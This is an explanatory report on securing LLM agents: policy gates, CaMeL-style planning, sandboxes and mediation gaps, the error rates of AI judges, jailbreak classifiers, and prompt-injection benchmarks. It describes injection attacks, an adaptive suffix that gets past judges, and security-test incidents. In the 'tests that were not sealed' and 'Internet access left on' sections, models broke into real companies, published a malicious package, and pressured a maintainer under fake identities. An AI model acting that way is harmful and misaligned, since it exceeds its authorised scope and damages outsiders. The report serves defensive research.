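| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Task success went up in every row. The two airline increases could be chance, since that test has only 50 tasks. The medical increase was clear against an agent with the same tools, but not against an agent that had the benchmark's original, more general tools and completed 64% of the tasks. These results suggest that the gates did not make the agents less useful and may have made them more useful.

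The researchers attribute this favourable result to the agents' second attempts after a block, since the error message identifies the broken rule. The scoring probably also helps, because some of the airline's simulated customers ask for refunds that its policy forbids, and a gate that blocks the refund can turn a failed task into a successful one. The result may not extend to broad rules, such as a ban on all email to strangers, that make some legitimate tasks impossible.

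*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for rules about the order of actions. The paper's system, Agent-C, checks each tool call while the model is generating it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. One rule requires a shop's agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and another allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account. Without Agent-C, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make that refund, although its instructions explicitly forbade it.

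Across retail and airline tasks, written instructions alone produced compliance of 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, both strong models of 2025. Agent-C, which checks the same rules in code, raised both figures to 100%. It also raised the share of tasks completed within the rules, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the mail

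A $200 cap limits a theft, but the thief can still take $200. A Google DeepMind system called CaMeL, published in 2025, goes further and prevents a stranger's email from adding any action to the assistant's plan. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. It extends his own proposal of 2023, which divided the work between two models. If the user asks for this week's electricity bill to be paid, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

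1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find the bill, extract the account number and the amount, make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the account number and the amount in a fixed format.
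4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The account number came from an email, so it carries an "untrusted" label, and so does anything that the program later derives from it.
5. Before the payment, a fixed rule checks the labels. It might allow payments to accounts that the user has already approved, and block any other payment or ask the user about it.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's password-reset messages. Only the quarantined model reads that instruction, and it can't send anything. The privileged model has already written the program, which contains no forwarding step. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

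An attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return false values, such as the thief's account number in place of the company's. The DeepMind researchers pointed out this weakness in Willison's original design, and the labels are meant to fix it. But the labels only record where a value came from and don't verify that it is true. If a forged bill asks for $180 and gives the electricity company's real account, the payment passes every check because it is within the cap and goes to an approved recipient.

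CaMeL also makes the assistant less useful. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran it with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the 97 user tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark set in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. With no attacks present, the assistant completed 49 tasks. In 22 others, CaMeL's rules allowed the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted, a problem that the researchers expect better models to reduce. In most of the remaining 26, the rules blocked a legitimate task, though a real assistant might have completed some of these after asking the user. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so we don't know how many more tasks it would have completed without the defence.

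This loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. One kind of task remains impossible however good the model is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer, points out that a two-model design can't handle a request whose steps are set out in untrusted data. For example, an assistant told to "do what the landlord's email asks" can't plan the task without reading the email, but CaMeL's guarantee depends on planning before reading any untrusted data.

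The guarantee can also disappear when developers combine several protected agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which one agent delegates work to others, each with its own CaMeL. They found that text that one agent treats as untrusted data can reach the next agent as a trusted instruction. They argue that, under mild assumptions, this flaw affects every such system that takes in untrusted data. In their tests, giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, which is a large reduction but not a guarantee. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

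CaMeLoT, a system built by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids part of Ray's limit on guarantees about the future by checking the finished plan. A gate can judge an action only by what has already happened, but a written plan also contains the steps still to come. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and checks each path before any tool runs, so it can reject a plan that opens a security incident and never resolves it or passes it on. The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for a security desk, and CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. That gap is unsurprising because they chose rules that CaMeL wasn't designed to express.

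Checking the plan doesn't guarantee the outcome, since a payment could still go unconfirmed if the confirmation service fails partway through. Some facts also can't be known before the run, such as who will have access to a shared file when the assistant sends it. CaMeLoT could therefore fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules on tool calls, and it leaves the others to checks during the run.

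### A rule can hold while the harm still happens

Ray's theorem guarantees that a gate will enforce a policy, but not that the policy covers every harm. The critics' best objection to fixed rules is that a rule can be sound, meaning that nothing ever breaks it, but still incomplete.

Anthropic's chat assistant Claude can open web pages, and a thief could use this to get data out because a web address can carry text. The thief could inject an instruction for the model to add the user's private details to an address on the thief's site and then open it. Anthropic countered this with a fixed rule, which Willison described in July 2026. Claude's page-opening tool would accept only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned, so the code always refused an address that the model had put together itself.

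But the tool also accepted links from pages it had already opened, and Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could exploit this to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, removed that permission. The code had worked as written, but the rule allowed too much. Changing the rule closed that route on every run and for every wording of the attack, which retraining a filter could not have ensured. The drawback is that Claude can no longer follow a link just because it appears on a page it has opened.

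Agent-C's identification rule has a similar weakness. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves with an email address, or with a name and postcode. Agent-C can guarantee that this step comes before the agent opens an order, but not that the person typing the email address is its owner.

Ewing worries that permitted actions can do harm in combination, such as reading the address book and then emailing an outsider. This worry is easier to answer because the decisions of Ray's gates can depend on the whole history. After the assistant has read the address book, the gate could set a flag and block all email to outsiders, much as it does after the user revokes access. But someone still has to think of the dangerous combination beforehand, and the rule would also block a user who wants to send party invitations to everyone in the address book.

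Anticipating everything takes a lot of work. Hong and colleagues' automated hazard analysis of the medical-records assistant produced 5,138 candidate requirements before they sampled them and merged similar ones. CaMeL's designers concede that users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, said that any system requiring this of ordinary users made him "deeply nervous", and that he still hadn't fully mastered the permission rules of Amazon's cloud service.

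The objection is more serious for agents that can do more. An airline's booking agent has a short list of tools, so its operator can consider what each could do wrong. A programming agent that can run any command has no such list. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules that applied across all its tasks, while five of the 25 for specialised agents did.

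## Do the controls see everything the program does?

A $200 payment limit protects the user only if every payment passes through the gate that enforces it. Suppose the email assistant can also run code, and the bank password is in a file that this code can read. The code could then bypass the gate by contacting the bank directly and pay $500, even though the rule is correct and the gate works.

In security engineering, complete mediation is the requirement that every action pass a check. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which applies the principle to programming agents, credits it to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They required the check to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal use, and they required a reliable way to identify the source of each request. They also distrusted designs that save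 time by reusing an earlier decision, because the permission may have changed since. For example, if the user removes a payee at noon, a gate that reuses its approval from the morning will still allow payments to that payee.

A developer can add a gate by wrapping each tool in code that calls the gate first, but this protects only the tools that the developer remembers to wrap. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) instead enforces the gate through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files, start other programs or use the network. The tool runs in a private network whose only exit leads to the gate, so the kernel blocks any connection that would bypass it. This covers all the tool's network traffic, but files and memory that the tool shares with other programs need separate controls.

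### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures how close existing products come to complete mediation. It lists 15 kinds of path by which a model's decision can take effect. On one path, for example, the harness sends a request over the network to a separate program that provides a tool. The paper also identifies eight placements for a control, including no control at all, and the paths each placement could check. Several placements use a gateway, which is a gate on the connection between the harness and its tools.

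| Placement | Paths checked, out of 15 | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for networked tools | 1 | The content of each request it relays |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | The same |
| The same, with local tools also routed through the gateway | 3 | The same |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
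| The harness's checks plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| A rule engine inside the harness | 5 | The arguments of each call |
| The kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and the history of each process |

The counts leave out paths that a placement covers only in some installations. Blocking direct network access also stops one path outright, without checking it.

Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks leaves the count at five, because the harness already covers the path the gateway checks. Five of the 15 paths escape every placement above the kernel, so a company could combine several products at those placements and still have the same five gaps. Most of the products the researchers classified sit at placements that cover few paths. ActPlane, the system that enforces agents' rules inside the operating system, was the only one they found that checks actions in the kernel.

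### What happened to fifteen test actions

The researchers then ran 15 actions at each placement. They replayed a fixed list of actions through a harness instead of letting a model choose them, so every run was the same. A control's log doesn't show what the control missed, so a separate sensor recorded the activity that reached the kernel, and the researchers compared the two records. They counted an action as checked if the control had made a decision about it, as prevented if something else had stopped it, and as bypassed if it took effect without a decision from the control. Before each run, they tried an action that the control's rules forbade and continued only if the control refused it.

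Together, a gateway and the harness's own checks covered all seven tool calls in the test, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run. The controls' logs contained decisions on the seven tool calls and no record of the other eight actions.

ActPlane also checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and blocking one. Because it runs in the kernel, it could have checked many more. But a kernel-level control checks an operation only if its developers have attached code, called a hook, to that operation, and ActPlane's hooks didn't cover the other eight actions. It was also harder to install because it loaded on only one of the Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

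The two results look alike but involve different actions. ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the gateway and the harness had missed, but none of the seven tool calls that they had checked. Running all three together might have covered 14 of the 15. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test this, though they recommend combining checks in the harness with monitoring in the kernel.

These placements also differ in how much they reveal about an action. When the assistant sends an email, a check in the harness can read the recipient and the text. The kernel's record shows only that some process sent data to the mail server's address, not the message or the tool call behind it, and it also includes activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. A kernel-level rule could therefore block all contact with the bank, but it couldn't distinguish a $50 payment from a $500 one. The $200 limit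 has to be enforced where the amount is readable, and fewer of the program's actions pass through those places.

The study's test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on analysis of the designs. The researchers drew up the list of paths with the help of two AI models and don't prove that it is complete. "Checked" means only that an action reached the control, which might still approve a theft because of a badly written rule. The kernel-level test included only one refusal, and nobody attacked any of the controls. The study gives good evidence that some actions go unchecked in common set-ups, but it can't show how often an attacker would succeed or how often the controls would judge a checked action correctly.

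### Taking away the means

A sandbox limits harm without judging whether an action is right. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a gate evaluates a proposed tool call before the harness runs it, while a sandbox denies access when running code tries to use a file or a connection. If a working sandbox contains no copy of the user's tax records, no command inside it can read them, whatever led the program to run that command. This makes sandboxes very useful for programming agents that can run any command.

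An empty sandbox would be very safe but useless, so operators have to decide what to put inside. They give the program some files, some network access and some way to use accounts, and each of these leaves room for harm.

The operator gives the program one folder and hides the rest of the disk. The design in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* works out each file's true location before allowing access, so that a shortcut inside the folder can't lead outside it. The program can still delete or corrupt anything in the folder, which may hold a month of someone's work. Making the folder read-only would prevent that, but it would also stop the program from editing the files. A backup that the program can't reach is often better, since it lets the operator restore the files.

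Network controls allow connections only to addresses the operator has listed. For the email assistant, the list might contain just the mail server and the bank. But the mail server will deliver a message to anyone, so the assistant could send the user's private letters to a thief without breaking the network rule. Removing the mail server from the list would close this route, but the assistant could no longer handle email. A gate on recipients works better because it can block mail to strangers and allow mail to colleagues.

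**Credentials.** The operator keeps the bank password outside the sandbox, and a separate service adds it to each payment request. An injected instruction can't make the assistant reveal the password, because the assistant never has it. The assistant can still request payments, and the service will make any that its rules allow. Narrower credentials, such as access to one account with a small balance, reduce the possible loss.

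A useful sandbox often needs a gate at its exits. The system in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* gives the sandboxed program no direct network access. When the gate approves a web request, the harness sends it from outside the sandbox. This is intended, so it isn't an escape, but the sandbox no longer limits the request, whose safety now depends on the gate's decision. The sandbox mainly makes the gate hard to bypass, which brings the system closer to complete mediation.

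### The tests that were not sealed

Several AI companies discovered in 2026 that their models had attacked real organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. Isolation matters more in these exercises than in most uses of an agent, because the model is told to attack.

The fullest company account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had used test environments built by a company called Irregular. Its prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. In six runs, Anthropic's models went on to break into the systems of three real organisations:

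- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. Across four runs it extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
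- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The tests weren't isolated from the internet, so the models had no barrier to defeat. Anthropic had also left out the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It argues that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions, but its account describes no test of that claim. Telling the models in the prompt that they had no internet access couldn't close the connection, and it probably made matters worse by leading them to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

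The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, but nobody noticed any of them until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. That failure was different because OpenAI's test environment was isolated, and the models used a previously unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic's account doesn't give the number of reviewed runs that had an open connection, so the six runs it identified can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour.

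Irregular's other customers had the same problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of one issue. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that it got into one by trying passwords repeatedly and into the other two with login details found in public code repositories. Irregular blamed human error for the overlap between a fictional company's name and a real domain, and said that some environments had internet access by mistake. Google said that Gemini caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies.

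Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw in an outside company's service. Meta learned of it from Irregular. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that OpenAI's case at Irregular, which was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, again involved a fictional target with the same name as a real website.

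Irregular insists that none of this was a "sandbox escape", and Constantin agrees that there was no containment. She concludes that the incidents show more about how one supplier was managed than about four companies losing control of four models. That is a fair account of the cause, but models from four developers attacked real systems once the connection was open, so the companies can't rely on a model's training to make up for missing isolation.

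Someone might have exposed the fault simply by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before starting, much as Toyoda and colleagues tried a forbidden action before each run. Anthropic lists a check of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

These cases also provide evidence that critics of "security theatre" usually lack: the companies' confidence was false. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open. Still, "theatre" is a poor description, because both companies intended the isolation to be real. They had made a mistake and had no routine that would catch it.

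### Internet access left on by choice

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a related incident with a different cause. It covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

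Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, using several invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

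Going by the figures, Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate may not hold in other settings, because the exercise was hard and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve by the intended route. But agents also went out of scope in runs with adequate instructions. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left accounts and files online with instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used them.

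AISI's sandbox ran the agents on virtual machines (simulated computers) to keep them away from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out or attack those systems. The sandbox protected only AISI. Restricting what the agents could do online might have protected outsiders, but AISI had chosen not to, although it used finer network controls in all its other tests. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

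AISI is now adding such controls to its hacking exercises, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. A list of approved websites may not be enough. The agent submitted its malicious code through GitHub, where programmers both download tools and propose changes to other people's software. Blocking the whole site would deny the agents useful tools, but allowing it would leave the same opening. To permit downloads and forbid posting, the control would need to inspect each request as well as its destination.

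## How often do AI filters and judges fail?

When no fixed rule can settle whether to allow a request, operators rely on filters and AI judges, which make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a filter or judge lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of legitimate cases that it stops. Readers can't tell from a claim such as "95% accurate" how many of the errors are of each kind.

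### From a score to a decision

Most filters and judges produce a score, then a decision. In Ray's experiments for *What Can Be Enforced?*, judges rated each action from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly a violation). The operator chooses a threshold, and the gate blocks everything that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more legitimate ones, because some legitimate actions look more suspicious than some harmful ones.

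One of Ray's judges is a simulation in which this trade-off is easy to calculate. Legitimate actions get scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and harmful actions get scores on a curve of the same width centred 2.5 standard deviations higher. The curves overlap, so every threshold produces errors:

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1% | 43% |
| 0.85 | 5% | 20% |
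| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2.33 | 43% | 1% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this judge misses only 1% of attacks or that it blocks only 1% of legitimate actions, but the judge can't do both at once.

When harmful actions are rare, even a false-block rate that seems low can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose the email assistant proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the operator chooses the threshold of 1.25. The gate stops about nine of the ten harmful actions, but also about 105 of the 990 legitimate ones. More than 90% of its blocks are therefore mistakes, and an operator who gets tired of them will be tempted to raise the threshold.

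### The best trade available

Ray's second theorem says how good the trade-off can get. It covers a single decision, in a setting where the gate has no influence on what the agent proposes:

*B*\*(β) = roc(β)

Here β is the miss rate that the operator will tolerate, and *B*\*(β) is the lowest false-block rate that any gate can achieve at that miss rate. On the right, roc(β) is the lowest false-block rate that any statistical test can achieve at miss rate β using the same information as the gate. The curve of roc(β) over all values of β is called the frontier. The best test computes how many times more likely the available information would be if the action were harmful than if it were legitimate, and blocks the action when that ratio is high enough. In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that this test is the best possible, and Ray applies their result to gates.

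Combining or wrapping judges cannot beat the frontier for the information they receive. Most real judges fall short of that frontier, so a better model or prompt can still help. Once a judge reaches the frontier, only more information can improve its results.

Ray tested whether knowing the source of an instruction helps a judge spot unauthorised tool calls. He took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, the benchmark other researchers used to test CaMeL, and made two versions of each. The versions differed only in whether the instruction behind the call came from the user or from an untrusted tool result, so a judge that saw only the call would have to guess. When the judges could also see the source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as riskier in nearly every pair, scoring 0.967 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Smaller models benefited little or not at all. One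 with 3 billion parameters scored 0.561, and one with half a billion scored exactly 0.5.

### Twenty-three judges on the same cases

In his main comparison, Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were goals that an attacker might inject. He summarised each judge by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random harmful case higher than a random legitimate one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. The simulated judge in the table above has an AUC of about 0.96, so its trade-off is probably better than those of the real judges.

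The test was hard in that the judges saw only the instructions, not the events leading up to them. "Send the file to Anna" may be harmless or a theft, depending on who asked. On a different set of 60 labelled actions, written to cover clear policy violations, the judge with 7 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.98. Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta released for general use. It missed 15% of violations on those 60 actions and 46% on AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10% on both. A product's miss rate on one kind of harm is therefore weak evidence of its miss rate on another.

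Conformal calibration guarantees a maximum miss rate by setting the judge's threshold from the scores of known violations. Suppose an operator has 18 known violations and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. A new violation from the same source is equally likely to hold any rank among the 19, so the chance that it scores lowest and gets through is at most 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. This limit holds whatever the judge's quality, but a bad judge will produce more false blocks.

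When Ray asked for a 5% guarantee, the method set all 23 judges to block everything because there was too little data. Ray split the 35 violations in half for calibration and testing, which left at most 18 for setting the threshold. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19, and a 1% guarantee would need 99.

At a looser target of 10%, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. At a 20% target, it missed about 14% of violations, although the sample was so small that the true rate could be as high as 26%.

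### What happens after a block

All of these figures come from judging fixed lists. Ray also ran a live agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes, first without a gate and then with each of two gates. Each episode combined a user's task with an attempt at prompt injection. The gates used different models and different thresholds:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
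| None | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Strict (3-billion-parameter judge) | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| Light (7-billion-parameter judge) | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The strict gate stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But any gate that blocks most tool calls will stop most attacks, so this doesn't show that the judge detected them. The harm was clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the strict gate blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%. The light gate did little harm, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be chance. The agent was a small model that completed only a quarter of its tasks without a gate, and Ray used a single, well-known type of attack, so these rates won't carry over to a leading commercial agent.

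Some attacks succeeded only with a gate in place. Ray reran the 389 episodes from the three task sets in which attacks had worked, and compared each gated run with an ungated run of the same episode. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the ungated run and five only in the gated run. With the light gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so it seemed to cause nearly as many successful attacks as it prevented.

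Ray's explanation is that a block changes what the agent does next. If the gate stops the email assistant from opening one message, the assistant may instead open another that contains an injected instruction and that it would not otherwise have reached. Some of the difference may also be ordinary variation between runs, since the agent without the gate fell for 45 attacks in the first run of these episodes and 38 in the second.

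Ray also describes two agents that behave identically when nothing blocks them and that a judge scores equally well. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. Only the first is easy to keep safe, but no test that never blocks the agents could distinguish them.

A gate can block fewer legitimate actions at the same risk of harm if it takes its earlier decisions into account. In a simple two-step model, Ray calculated that a gate with one fixed threshold must block an average of 1.14 legitimate actions per run to keep the risk of harm at 5%. A gate that also uses the score of the action it has just blocked must block only 0.55, because an agent whose last proposal looked dangerous is more likely to propose something dangerous again.

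### Why a guarantee lapses under attack

Conformal calibration assumes that future violations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. This is often reasonable for accidents, since the assistant may misread bills this month in much the same way as it did last month. An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks the assumption by looking for violations that get low scores.

Ray puts a limit on the damage. Suppose calibration guarantees that at most a share δ of runs will be unsafe, and each run contains *H* actions. Let η be the most that an attacker can add to the chance of a miss on any one action by changing the text that the judge sees. Then:

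share of unsafe runs ≤ δ + *H*η

If the guarantee is 5%, a run has 20 actions and the attacker can add two percentage points to each miss rate, the limit rises to 5% + 20 × 2% = 45%. An operator who knew η could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target if η were small enough (below 0.25 percentage points in this example). But the operator needs an upper bound on η, and testing gives only a lower bound, from the best attack found so far.

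Many AI judges miss far too many violations when a short piece of text is added to them. Ray added the same 16 tokens to the text of each violation, without changing the request. With the threshold held at 50 out of 100, the miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges he tested. Gemma 2's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The other three judges, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no clear change. Ray chose the addition in advance and used it for every judge, so an attacker who tailored it to a particular judge could expect to do at least as well.

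According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), stronger adaptive attacks also get past other teams' defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

### Filters that got better

Some defences have improved a great deal since 2024. The best-documented example is a set of Anthropic filters meant to stop jailbreaks that would extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss, and used it to generate many artificial examples. It then trained two classifiers on these examples, one to screen the user's prompts and one to screen the model's answers as they appeared.

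Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computing use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak (a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field), and they found one.

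*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, which improved mainly by using more information. The first system judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss an answer whose meaning was clear only from the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation together. This worked better but cost 50% more to run.

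They then reduced the cost in two steps. A cheap classifier screened everything and passed only suspicious conversations, about 10% of traffic, to a more accurate one. A wrong alarm at the first stage no longer meant a refusal, so the first classifier could afford to be oversensitive. Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the numbers a model has already computed while generating its answer. In an example based on one of Google's models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. The final system passes 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, where it combines the two scores:

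final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination beats either part alone because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes more often than two ordinary classifiers do.

Anthropic paid people to try to make each version answer eight forbidden questions. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single strategy got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

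| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version clearly saves money, adding only about 1% to the cost of running the model. How much it reduces false blocks depends on which earlier system it is compared with. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when the comparison is with the rebuilt first-generation system in the table.

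The gain in security is less certain than the table suggests, because the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some rounds. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak for the final version after about 1,700 hours of attacks.

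These figures also differ from ordinary miss rates, because a strategy that extracted answers to three of the eight questions wouldn't count. The paper gives a more conventional figure for the probe alone, which missed about 1.4% of attacks in a collection of some 7,000 recorded exchanges, though nobody had adapted those attacks to the probe.

Refusing one query in 2,000 while stopping nearly all known attacks is far better than any result in Ray's experiments, partly because the task is easier. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a filter can block that subject without disturbing many users. The email assistant's filter can't distinguish a theft from a legitimate payment by subject, and the two may use the same words. Anthropic's low false-block rate therefore doesn't imply that a filter for prompt injection could match it.

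### Prompt injection in the system cards of 2026

Developers have also trained the models themselves to resist injected instructions, and they publish the results in system cards, which report a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The table gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Most of the figures come from a passage Schneier (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

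| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

In a separate test of agents that operate a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

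Progress has been fast. In an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Other leading models of late 2025 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%. The two benchmarks may differ, so the figures don't give an exact rate of improvement.

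Anthropic published the comparison in which its own models came first, although an outside company built the test. The 15-attempt limit can also understate the risk, because a real attacker can send thousands of emails. Opus 4.5's failure rate at 100 attempts was 13 times its rate at one.

The rates also depend heavily on how the attack arrives. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI generated those attacks with its automated system, GPT-Red, and found higher failure rates when attacks came through tools and outside content. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 3.1% of the time, about 60 times the 0.05% rate. The test with outside content is the relevant one for an assistant that reads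 email.

Extra safeguards around the model can lower the rate further. In programming tasks, they cut an adaptive automated attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*. That reduction of about 70% is useful but well short of solving the problem.

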